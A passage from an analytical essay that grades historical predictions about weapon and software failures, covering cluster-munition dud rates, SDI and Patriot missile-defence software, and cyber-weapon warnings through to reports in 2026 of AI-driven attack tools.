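| Size or probability | Not checkable: no combat data | Wrong: about ten times too low | Not addressed |
| Timing | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
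| Conditions of use | Wrong | Partly right: hard ground, but perhaps a stronger charge | Right |
| Did anyone act on it? | Partly right: a late investigation and few improved rockets | Right: armies relied on it | Partly right: a redesign, but later failures |

The last grade for the M85 is no compliment, since the armies were acting on a false reassurance.

### What legal reviewers must assume

Errors in testing can also carry over into the legal review that Article 36 requires for a new weapon. Reviewers ask, among other things, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can direct it at fighters rather than civilians. To answer the second question, they need to know how far from the target the weapon lands and how often it leaves explosives behind. These figures may be design goals early on, but later they come mostly from tests.

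Reviewers assess a weapon's normal use, which they take to be the use that the state expects at the time of the review. Soldiers could use almost any weapon unlawfully, so a review that considered every possible misuse would have to reject nearly all of them. This limit is sensible, but it makes the legal finding depend on the planners' assumptions. A lawyer who accepted the Army's European scenario for the M77 would have had little reason to ask who might cross the target area afterwards.

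The United States faces similar questions under the general laws of war. Kenneth Israel's task force defended cluster munitions as lawful in themselves, explaining that military lawyers and technical experts assess each target separately and allow for known failure rates. This safeguard depends on those rates being accurate. If gunners planned to fire 100 M85 shells, containing 4,900 submunitions, near a village, they would expect about 36 duds at the British figure of 0.74 percent, but about 525 at the rate found in Lebanon. A commander might reasonably judge the danger to civilians acceptable with 36 duds and excessive with 525.

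Jamming causes a similar problem for findings that depend on accuracy. A bomb that normally lands within a few metres of its target may be suitable for a crowded district, but not if a jammer can send it three-quarters of a mile away. Excalibur's designers reduced this risk by preventing the shell from exploding if it never picks up a GPS signal. JDAM's record in Ukraine would be a good reason for a state to reopen its review of the bomb, or at least to restrict where its forces use it. Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders usually cannot find out what failure rate, or what kind of enemy, the reviewers assumed.

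## Predicting the failures of automated missile defence

The United States had no way to test the missile shield that President Reagan proposed in March 1983 even as roughly as armies test shells and submunitions on a range before a war. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was meant to stop Soviet nuclear missiles with interceptors in orbit and on the ground, and later with lasers and particle beams. Computers would have to run the battle, because a missile takes only about half an hour to arrive. No test could include thousands of Soviet warheads, unknown decoys and nuclear explosions, so predictions of whether the software would work had to rely on engineering analysis.

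### Parnas's argument

In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas submitted eight short essays with his resignation from a panel advising the Pentagon on computers for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), he argued that nobody could make the software trustworthy. He had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft and had no general objection to weapons research, so his critics could not easily dismiss him as an opponent of defence.

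His first point concerns software in general. If a bridge holds a ten-ton lorry and a twelve-ton lorry, an engineer can be fairly sure that it will hold an eleven-ton one, because a small change in load causes only a small change in strain. Engineers cannot make the same inference about software, because a program can handle one input correctly and fail on a slightly different one. A large program also has far too many possible states for anyone to test them all.

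Parnas's other points concern SDI in particular. The programmers would not know until the battle how enemy missiles and decoys behaved, or which of their own sensors and computers would survive. They could not test the system realistically beforehand, and the battle would be too short for repairs. Parnas thought the lack of time for repairs especially serious because military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field. Programmers flew by helicopter to Navy ships to fix software, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers.

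He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". This is a claim about what anyone could know before a war, not a prediction that the shield would fail, so even a shield that worked in a war would not have proved him wrong. Lin (1985) warned similarly in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* that reliable software for such a defence might be impossible to develop.

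### The 1988 forecast

Congress asked its own scientific advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), to examine the programme, including the software. OTA's report, *SDI* (1988), predicted a "significant probability" of catastrophic failure the first time the system was used in a real war. It defined a catastrophic failure as a fall to 10 percent or less of expected performance, so a system designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would stop no more than 1,000. OTA gave no figure for the probability, and explained only that it was large enough to take seriously.

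The first reason was the lack of a realistic full test. Even simple programs have too many possible inputs to check. A calculator that adds two eight-digit numbers, positive or negative, has about 4 × 10¹⁶ possible pairs, and testing them at one per second would take about 1.3 billion years. Programmers therefore test a sample of likely situations and rely on long use to reveal the remaining errors, but SDI would probably be used only once.

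The second reason was that the threat would keep changing. Whenever the Soviet Union introduced a new missile or decoy, American programmers would have to change the software, so Moscow would partly control how often it changed. Each change can introduce new errors, and in an old, complex program the changes eventually add more errors than they remove. OTA thought the system might never pass even its peacetime tests.

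The third reason was unforeseen interactions. To protect against failures, the space shuttle had four identical computers that voted on critical calculations, and a fifth running a different program as a backup. This safeguard itself caused a failure shortly before an early launch, when the fifth computer could not synchronise with the other four and NASA had to postpone the flight for a day.

OTA also listed seven characteristics of software that people have good reason to trust, including extensive use, a predictable environment, stable requirements and well-understood predecessors. The American telephone network had at least six of them. SDI lacked five, and it was too early to judge the other two.

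Parnas sat on OTA's advisory panel, so his warning and OTA's were not independent. But the panel also included executives from weapons makers such as Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas, and OTA took sole responsibility for its conclusions.

### The defenders' replies

The Pentagon office in charge of SDI had its own panel, the Eastport Study Group, which accepted in *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986) that the software would contain errors but thought a workable system was within reach. The panel suggested letting the battle computers work more independently. If they did not share tracking data while the enemy missiles were still climbing, the defence would need about 20 percent more interceptors, but the software would be simpler. This was a sensible trade to consider, though OTA noted that the analysis behind the 20 percent figure was not available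 and that nobody could measure the gain in reliability.

Another reply was that programmers might prove mathematically that the software was correct. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft in the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, says that no law of computer science rules this out, even for the most complex programs.

A proof that a program is correct shows only that it does what its specification requires. If the specification describes the wrong decoys, a program that matches it perfectly will still fail.

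Solomon Buchsbaum, a senior executive at AT&T Bell Laboratories, argued that the telephone network already had most of the essential features of SDI's battle-management system. However, telephone engineers can predict the traffic, reroute calls around a broken switch and put old equipment back if its replacement fails. Designers and maintainers of Bell's switching systems told Congress that newly installed network software had about one error per thousand lines. At that rate, a program of six million lines, twice the size of the Pentagon's largest, would start with about 6,000 errors.

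SDI officials also pointed out that the armed forces had deployed other systems, such as the Minuteman nuclear missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defence system, without testing them completely. These examples offered little reassurance, because nobody has ever fired Minuteman in a war, and in July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser equipped with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, traces that disaster partly to decisions made early in the design of the software.

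Much of the public argument was about what "significant probability" meant. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* said the system "likely would" fail catastrophically. The heads of OTA and the SDI office then wrote a joint letter to the press saying that a significant probability is not the same as a likelihood. *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, went further and called the chance of failure remote. Neither "likely" nor "remote" matches OTA's own explanation, and OTA could have prevented both readings by giving even a rough number.

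The Heritage paper argues more convincingly that a shield that might stop 30 percent of warheads could deter an attack, because Soviet planners would not know which warheads would get through. OTA agreed that a government might reasonably trust a system for deterrence if the system had passed every peacetime test. But if such a shield failed in OTA's sense during a war, it would stop at most 3 percent of warheads.

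The United States never built the system, so nobody has tested OTA's prediction directly. The closest test is the Patriot, a much smaller system that the Army used against Iraqi missiles in 1991. The Patriot should have been easier to get right, since it defended small areas and engineers could change its software between attacks. Its failures therefore give some support to OTA's reasoning, but they can't show how SDI would have performed.

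### A third of a second at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains why the Patriot battery protecting the area never fired at the missile.

After detecting a missile, the Patriot's computer predicted where it would be next, and the radar then examined only that part of the sky. The prediction depended on the time, which the computer counted in tenths of a second and converted into seconds. In binary, one tenth is an endless fraction, as one third is in decimals, and the computer kept only 24 binary digits. This made the converted time too small by about 0.000000095 seconds for every tick of the clock. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks:

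3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels about 2,000 metres in a second, so the radar was looking nearly 700 metres away from the right place.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Radar error (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The designers had expected the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place, ran for days, and faced missiles that flew at five times the speed of sound. The longer running time and the faster targets both increased the error. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

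On February 11, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the Patriot's search area had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of operation. The Patriot would lose its target at a shift of 50 percent, and because the error grew steadily, it would reach that point after 20 hours (8 × 50/20). Army officials did not make this calculation. They assumed that American crews were not running their batteries for that long, and on February 21 they warned the crews only about "very long run times", without saying how long that was. The Army had released corrected software on February 16, but it did not reach Dhahran until February 26, the day after the attack.

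Of OTA's three reasons, the lack of realistic testing best fits this failure. The Army ran an endurance test only after the war. The changed threat also contributed, but the fault was a simple rounding error that required no complicated interaction. *Machine Failing* argues that the accident was avoidable because specialists understood the problem and had a remedy, and blames poor communication between the soldiers who used the system and the contractors who wrote its software. The case also supports Parnas's view of how software becomes reliable, since field use revealed the error and engineers corrected it, though too late to prevent the accident.

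Dhahran was one failure in a campaign whose overall record is disputed. According to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003), the Army first claimed that Patriots had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds, then later lowered its estimate to 79 percent over Saudi Arabia and 40 percent over Israel. Slate reports that GAO later put the figure at 9 percent and the Israeli military put it at 2 percent. The evidence was poor. When GAO checked an interim claim of 70 percent, it found that some crews had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched.

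If the lowest figures are right, the Patriot met OTA's definition of a catastrophic failure in its first war against ballistic missiles. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, the Scuds broke up and corkscrewed as they came down, which the Patriot's test targets had not done. This was a bigger problem than rounding errors. Parnas's first objection to SDI had been that nobody could know in advance how the targets would behave.

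### Friendly aircraft in 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot did much better against missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But Patriots also shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery that he mistook for an enemy one.

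The board identified three weaknesses. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft worked very badly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries received little information from other radars and could be "very much alone". The Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software.

Such a design makes sense during a heavy missile attack, when there is no time to deliberate. In Iraq, however, the coalition flew 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile engaged. Even a system that wrongly fired on only one in every 20,000 of those flights would be expected to shoot down two aircraft.

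John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, describes the second shooting in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He explains that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that there would be a second look before any launch. When radar interference created a false missile track, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The precaution had created a new way to fire by mistake, much as the shuttle's backup computer had added a possible cause of launch delays.

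### Who warned about automatic mode?

Hawley's early studies, which began before the Army put the Patriot into service in 1984, suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. A contractor's engineer told him that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system designed for the opening of a nuclear war, fought at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft would have been rare there, but they were common in the lower airspace where the Patriot operated. The Army therefore initially instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

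The 1991 war changed that, because ballistic missiles arrived too quickly for crews to control each step by hand. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was pleased with the Patriot after the war and relied more on its automatic mode. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the known problems of people supervising automated systems and urged the Army's developers and trainers to be careful. He says his warning had no effect. After the 2003 shootings the Army asked him to investigate, and he concluded that it had trusted the system in a "naïve manner" and had not prepared crews to supervise it.

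This is good evidence that a warning was given, but most of it comes from the person who gave it, writing 25 years later. The 1992 version of his paper was unpublished, so outsiders could not have scored it at the time. The original instructions against automatic mode are more persuasive, because they show that the Army had once accepted the point.

Overtrust is also only part of the explanation, and *Machine Failing* puts more weight on how the Army bought its software, which gave soldiers little say until it was too late to change the design. Hawley recalled an early control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already paid for the panel, so it went into service. This account fits the F/A-18 case better, since the commanders were already suspicious of the system and the officer misunderstood what his order would do. Both explanations support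 the board's recommendation to change the software and displays as well as the training.

### What the engineering analysis delivered

The predictions about SDI can't be graded, so the table compares the general warnings about missile-defence software with what happened at Dhahran, and Hawley's warnings with the 2003 shootdowns.

| Question | Parnas and OTA, judged by Dhahran | Hawley, judged by 2003 |
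|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Right: the defence missed a missile | Right: automatic mode endangered aircraft |
| Cause | Partly right: an error that testing had missed, but a simple one | Partly right: overtrust, but also poor identification and controls |
| Size or probability | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Timing | Partly right: in the first war, but weeks into it | Not addressed |
| Conditions of use | Right: they differed from the design | Right: many friendly aircraft |
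| Did anyone act on it? | Not checkable: the warning was about SDI | Partly right: early instructions, later abandoned |

OTA also briefly mentioned that an unsafe system might accidentally destroy a satellite or a space shuttle. This risk was closer to the events of 2003 than OTA's main warning about missiles getting through, but it received much less attention.

The engineering analyses by Parnas and OTA described the type of failure and the circumstances that would produce it, but no reader could have worked out from them that a clock would drift, that 20 hours was the limit or that Dhahran was in danger. Only measurements of a working system revealed the particular fault. The Israelis had these measurements because they attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had declined to use recorders for fear that they might shut the system down.

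A prediction that complex software will fail is almost certain to come true if any fault at any time counts. In 1990, predicting that Patriot would have a serious software error would have been safe but of little use to a commander. OTA's forecast was more demanding because it specified a 90 percent loss of performance at first use. But it gave no probability, so if the system had worked in its first war, that would have counted only slightly against the forecast.

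The more useful claim in both Parnas and OTA is that software becomes dependable through long use in stable conditions and is least dependable when conditions are new. Events could have shown this to be false, but the Patriot's record fits it fairly well. The system performed poorly against unfamiliar missiles in 1991, performed well against missiles in 2003 after twelve years of changes, and made fatal mistakes when many friendly aircraft were in the sky. But the Iraqi missiles of 2003 were also slower and did not break up, which may explain much of the improvement. One weapon in two wars is a small sample, and writers on this subject choose the Patriot because it failed. Nobody seems to have listed every comparable system and counted how many worked the first time.

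Even without such a count, an Army official in 1990 could have used the comparison to decide what to check before sending the Patriot to the Gulf. The system's targets, location and hours of operation were all about to change. The hours were the easiest to test, because that only required leaving a battery switched on for a few days.

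## Warnings and scenarios about cyber weapons

A cyber weapon is a program or technique for breaking into other people's computers to spy, steal or do damage. Its user searches for programming mistakes like those that made the Patriot's software fail. Anyone forecasting the harm therefore has to predict what attackers will want as well as what they can do. American officials and scientists have tried to do this since 1970. Their most famous prediction was that an enemy would one day paralyse the country through its computers. A less famous one was that attack tools would spread out of control. The two need separate scores because only the second has come true.

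### Weaknesses described in 1970

In 1967 the Pentagon set up a task force on computer security, chaired by Willis Ware of RAND. Several people could now use one computer at the same time, some from distant terminals, so locking the machine in a guarded room no longer protected the secrets on it. *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970) described how an intruder might get in. A user could guess a four-digit access code. Programmers might leave a "trap-door", a hidden entrance built for convenience during development. Operating systems were too large to test under every condition, so an attacker could search for loopholes that the designers had missed.

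This list has remained highly relevant. In 2001, *Ware to Start?*, a paper for university teachers, recommended that courses on computer security begin with Ware's report, because the problems it described were still current even though the machines no longer existed. But Ware gave no probabilities and covered only classified information. He noted that industry had the same weaknesses but did not address them. The Pentagon kept the report confidential until 1975, so most companies and civilian agencies could not act on it.

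In 1991 a committee of the National Research Council extended the warning to the whole of society. Computers by then controlled power, aviation and finance, and the committee thought that a terrorist might soon do "more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb". It conceded that there had been no known successful systematic attack on a critical system, but believed that one would happen soon. It also predicted that disruptions would become more common as computers spread, because few buyers outside defence and banking demanded security, and this prediction proved more accurate.

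### Eligible Receiver and the 1997 commission

The phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor", which refers to Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet in 1941, also dates from 1991. *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Lawson and Middleton, 2019) traced it and its variants through the next 25 years of American debate. The phrase kept much the same meaning, a sudden attack through computers with catastrophic physical effects. Government officials did the most to spread the idea, though they were often vague about who would attack and often had little evidence. The news media repeated their claims uncritically.

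The best evidence for the warnings about cyber weapons came from Eligible Receiver, a secret military exercise in June 1997. A team from the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying agency, played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make the United States change its policies. The team used ordinary equipment and hacking tools from the internet. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) uses declassified documents to show that the scenario also included hostage-taking and a hijacked ship. One team member recalled that the defenders were losing by the third day, and that the attackers had used only about 30 percent of their capabilities.

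According to the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection's *Critical Foundations* (1997), the exercise's attacks on power and telephone companies were scripted. The controllers announced the outages, and everyone else reacted as if they were real. Security Magazine's *Four days in June* describes this part as a tabletop game. The exercise therefore did not prove that hackers could shut down the American power grid, although Government Executive's *Demo shows hackers could cripple military networks* (1998) relayed a newspaper report that it had "proved" they could easily do so within days.

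The team carried out a real attack on the military's own networks. For three months it probed several hundred unclassified networks, without inside information and within American law. It broke into many of them and gained an administrator's full control of some. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, later said that the team also had to prove it knew how to take down the power system, but the Pentagon did not publish the proof.

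In February 1998 real intruders broke into military computers, in an incident code-named Solar Sunrise. A briefing by the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the intrusions had confirmed the exercise's findings. They did confirm that the defences were weak, but the intruders turned out to be two Californian teenagers who did little damage, so the incident also showed that a break-in can fall far short of a disaster.

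The presidential commission, which the exercise's organisers briefed that June, was more careful than many of the people who later cited it. After fifteen months of work it had found no evidence of an impending attack that could cripple the country's infrastructure, and its chairman saw "no electronic disaster around the corner". It thought that bombs and other physical means were probably still the greater worry. What alarmed the commission was capability, which it illustrated with a projection:

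| Worldwide | 1996 | 2002 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Devices with access to the web | 32 million | 300 million |
| People with the skills for a cyberattack | 17 million | 19 million |

By these figures, the number of targets would grow about ninefold, while the number of possible attackers would grow by only 12 percent. The second row seems to count almost anyone with the relevant technical training. The commission noted that a threat traditionally means a capability linked to hostile intent, but it had no comparable figures for intent.

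### What an exercise can show

The multiplication rule from probabilistic risk analysis helps to show what Eligible Receiver had established. The chance of a disaster in a given year is roughly

p(someone tries) × p(they get in, if they try) × p(disaster follows, if they get in)

The organisers supplied the first factor by ordering the team to attack. The real break-ins were good evidence about the second factor, at least for military networks. The script supplied the third factor for the power grid.

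Suppose the exercise persuaded officials that a serious attacker had a 90 percent chance of breaking in, rather than 50 percent. Assume also that half of break-ins would end in disaster. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone tries, the annual risk of disaster rises from 0.25 to 0.45 percent. If the chance of an attempt is 20 percent, the risk rises from 5 to 9 percent. The exercise nearly doubles the estimate in both cases, but the estimate varies twentyfold depending on how likely an attempt is.

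A team playing the enemy in an exercise has nothing to lose by attacking, but a real government may fear retaliation or prefer to keep its access for spying. Terrorists might welcome a catastrophe but lacked the skill to cause one, and the Congressional Research Service's *Computer Attack and Cyber Terrorism* (2003) found no evidence that any terrorist organisation was actively planning to attack by computer. For a long time, then, the people most willing to cause a disaster were probably not those most able to. Jeh Johnson, the homeland security secretary, was one official who did separate likelihood from damage. E&E News' *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* quotes him calling a catastrophic attack on the grid "low probability relative to others, but high risk, high cost".

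The Eligible Receiver exercise was much more useful for fixing network weaknesses than for predicting what would happen. The briefing slides, *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, record that the NSA soon gave 80 percent of its list of weaknesses to the agency that ran the networks. The exercise also revealed that officers could not tell whether an attack was a crime or an act of war, so they did not know whether police or soldiers should respond. In December 1998 the Pentagon set up its first joint command for defending networks, which eventually became part of US Cyber Command.

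### The sceptics

The writer George Smith attacked the official evidence in 1998, in Issues in Science and Technology's *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* One of his targets was a figure that appeared in hundreds of articles, 250,000 hacker intrusions into Pentagon computers in 1995. The Pentagon had actually received about 500 reports. Officials assumed that victims reported only 0.2 percent of intrusions and divided:

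500 ÷ 0.002 = 250,000

The scientist who had led the investigation of a well-known break-in called the result bogus because the reports included users' own mistakes and harmless enquiries. Smith also pointed out that an executive at a company that sold computer security was a main author of a 1997 report urging the government to spend $580 million on computer security research.

Smith himself predicted that computer viruses would be useless as weapons. He argued that computers were too varied for one program to attack reliably, that programmers good enough to write a sophisticated virus could earn more elsewhere, and that anyone who knew the target well enough would have an insider there who could take a hammer to the machine. He added that a virus is as likely to infect friends as enemies, since armies everywhere buy the same commercial software. He thought it quite likely that nobody would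 notice a few extra viruses released during a war.

Later sceptics relied less on debunking. Thomas Rid, a scholar of war studies, argued from 2011 that cyber war would not take place. He defined an act of war as one that is violent, serves as a means to an end, and has a political purpose, and no cyberattack had met all three conditions. He classed what people called cyber war as sabotage, espionage or subversion. His argument usefully corrects the Pearl Harbor comparison, but it depends partly on his definition of war, under which an attack could ruin hundreds of companies without counting as war.

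In *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, Sean Lawson asked why people who wanted better security kept describing imaginary catastrophes. He found that they were frustrated by a lack of attention and believed fear would persuade people after sober argument had failed. Lawson compared their scenarios with real bombing campaigns, blackouts and natural disasters, in which panic and social collapse were rare. British officials had also wrongly expected mass panic in London.

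Unlike almost everyone else in the debate, the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness counted the publicly known cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011. They found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals had used cyberattacks against each other, mostly with minor effects, and concluded that governments were restraining themselves.

Their list gives a base rate, which the warnings lacked, but it has two weaknesses as a forecast of harm. First, it leaves out criminals, because it was compiled to study how states behave, and it could not include secret operations. Second, when damage is very uneven, the average of a hundred small incidents is a poor guide to the largest one to come. The incidents in the decade before 2012 were minor, but a single attack in 2017 may have cost more than all of them together.

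### The disaster that has not happened

No cyberattack has yet paralysed the United States. In November 2026, a series of outages at Microsoft and federal agencies revived fears of such an attack, but officials attributed most of the outages to technical faults, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The Agriculture Department did report a cybersecurity incident.

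American precautions might explain the quiet in the United States, so Ukraine, which a capable enemy did attack, is a useful comparison. In December 2015, while Russia was backing a war in eastern Ukraine, Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored it within about six hours, partly by driving to substations and working the switches by hand. A second attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The attacks proved that an intruder can switch off a power grid, so the warnings were right about the mechanism.

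On February 24, 2022, about an hour before the full-scale invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network belonging to the American company Viasat, which the Ukrainian military also used. The damage spread well beyond Ukraine, including to Germany, where operators lost remote contact with some 5,800 wind turbines. In April 2022 Ukrainian defenders stopped another attempted cyberattack on the country's power grid. In December 2023 hackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and about 24 million customers lost service, most of them for a few days.

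The cyberattack on Kyivstar was serious and came closest to the predicted national disaster. But Russia used missiles far more than cyberattacks, and the missiles destroyed power stations that no engineer could restart by hand. A government already at war has little reason to rely on a weapon whose effects its enemy can repair within days.

Ukraine's experience is strong evidence against the assumption that an attack on infrastructure would immediately paralyse a country. It isn't a perfect comparison, because Ukraine had years of practice and a great deal of foreign help by 2022, and a more automated grid might take longer to restart.

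### The tools that escaped

The other prediction got much less attention. In 2009 another committee of the National Research Council examined how the United States might use cyberattacks itself. It warned that the results of cyberattacks were harder to predict than those of ordinary weapons, and that the indirect effects could matter more than the direct ones.

The following year, security companies discovered Stuxnet, a program designed to destroy centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. It is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which have not acknowledged it. Stuxnet ruined roughly a thousand centrifuges, so Smith was wrong that viruses would be useless as weapons, although he had allowed that a dedicated military team might achieve far more than teenage hackers. The program also spread beyond the plant and infected about 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran.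 Almost none were damaged, because Stuxnet launched its attack only when it found the particular equipment used at Natanz.

Later attackers were less careful. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a method the NSA had developed for breaking into computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used the NSA's method in WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and English hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

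In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid a program now called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. NotPetya used the same NSA exploit and also stole passwords from each infected computer's memory, so a computer without Microsoft's fix could infect computers that had it. It spread from Ukrainian offices to the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. It also reached the Russian oil company Rosneft, hitting its user's friends as Smith had predicted such a weapon would.

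He was wrong that nobody would notice. Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to the president, confirmed that a White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion. The figure is plausible but rough. The six best-known corporate victims announced losses totaling roughly $2.3 billion, including $870 million at Merck and about $300 million at Maersk, and the White House did not publish its method for estimating the rest.

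The 1997 commission also partly anticipated how the NotPetya attack would work twenty years later, through a trusted supplier. It warned that companies repairing their software for the year 2000 would give outside contractors access to it, and that an adversary could exploit that access.

| Question | Sudden national disaster | Spread of uncontrolled tools |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Wrong so far: no country paralysed for long | Right: malicious programs hit bystanders and allies |
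| Cause | Partly right: hackers did switch off power, but only briefly | Partly right: shared software spread them, but the leak from the NSA was a surprise |
| Size or probability | Not addressed | Wrong in Smith's case, otherwise not addressed |
| Timing | Mostly not addressed | Not addressed |
| Conditions of use | Wrong: the main attacks on infrastructure came alongside a conventional war | Right: friends and enemies used the same software |
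| Did anyone act on it? | Partly right: new military commands, but weak civilian security | Partly right: a fix existed, but many had not installed it |

The grades in the first column apply to the popular scenario. The commission would get a better grade for timing, because it did not expect an imminent disaster. Most versions of the scenario had no deadline, so it can't be ruled out.

### Why crime got less attention

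While officials were preparing for a foreign enemy, criminals regularly exploited the same weaknesses with ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In May 2021 a ransomware gang broke into the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution and paid about $4.4 million. The attack caused fuel shortages, as people who had warned about attacks on energy infrastructure expected, but the attackers wanted money and said afterwards that they had not meant to cause problems for society.

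Criminal cyberattacks can also lead to deaths. In 2024 ransomware disabled a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, and one hospital trust later confirmed that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death.

A single internet crime usually does little damage compared with an imagined catastrophe, and victims often keep quiet about it, but the total is large. In 2024 people and companies reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI, much of it from fraud. Suppose a catastrophic attack would cost $500 billion and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. Its expected cost is $5 billion a year, less than a third of the reported losses. This comparison doesn't settle how to divide a budget because, as Kaplan and Garrick noted, people may sensibly pay extra to avoid a catastrophe. But nobody can make the comparison without an estimate of the attack's probability.

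The comparison with Pearl Harbor also implied that a military command should handle cyber threats, but the remedy for ransomware is mostly routine work by companies, such as installing updates and backing up files. In C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor?* (2019), the researchers who had traced the phrase called thinking in terms of Pearl Harbor "a dangerous distraction". Many critics made the same complaint after the 2016 presidential election, when Russian hackers stole and published Democratic Party emails while the country was watching for attacks on its power stations.

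It is hard to measure how much attention the scenarios diverted. Nobody has shown that governments would have spent the money on fighting fraud if they had feared a digital Pearl Harbor less, and some of the precautions help against both. The 1997 commission reported that insiders had been responsible for most of the exploitation of these weaknesses up to then. It recommended better everyday security and more information sharing, but people who cited its report tended to focus on the power grid.

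### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that artificial intelligence would transform cyber attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that by late September software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that attacks would grow, because defenders could not yet rely on AI as freely as attackers could.

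On November 24 Chismon and two colleagues reported "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September. Their explanation, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), was that attackers had adopted software in which an AI model carries out the steps of a break-in largely by itself. Developers had built these programs for red teaming, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find its weak points, as the NSA's team did in 1997. When run on cheap open models, they work faster than a person, search exhaustively and learn immediately from each failure. Chismon and his colleagues also said that the programs exploit no new kinds of weakness and are easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

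Artex, the most widely used of these programs, followed the same course as the leaked NSA exploit within a few months. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that Artex's developers released it openly in July and that others were misusing it within weeks. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8, but its removal did not stop the spread. A search of internet records up to November 24 found 8,427 exposed control panels, and 7,596 of them, or 90 percent, first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so this is not a count of attackers.

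On December 5, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that attackers had used AI since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world. The title follows a presidential order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". People still choose the targets, and the methods listed include password spraying (trying likely passwords on many accounts), which descends from the code-guessing that Ware described in 1970.

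The Five Eyes warning was right about the kind of harm and the timing, since the rise in attacks began about three months later. The size of the rise is impossible to grade because the NCSC called it "marked", the American cybersecurity agency CISA described the attacks as "numerous", and the FBI gave no count. Some of the increase may also come from closer monitoring. Artex is easy to recognise because it sometimes includes its own name in the requests it sends, while a tool that didn't identify itself would go uncounted.

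A later warning deserves less credit. On November 3, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, spoke of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). His agency later said that attacks had been rising since September. It is not yet clear whether the rise will become unprecedented.

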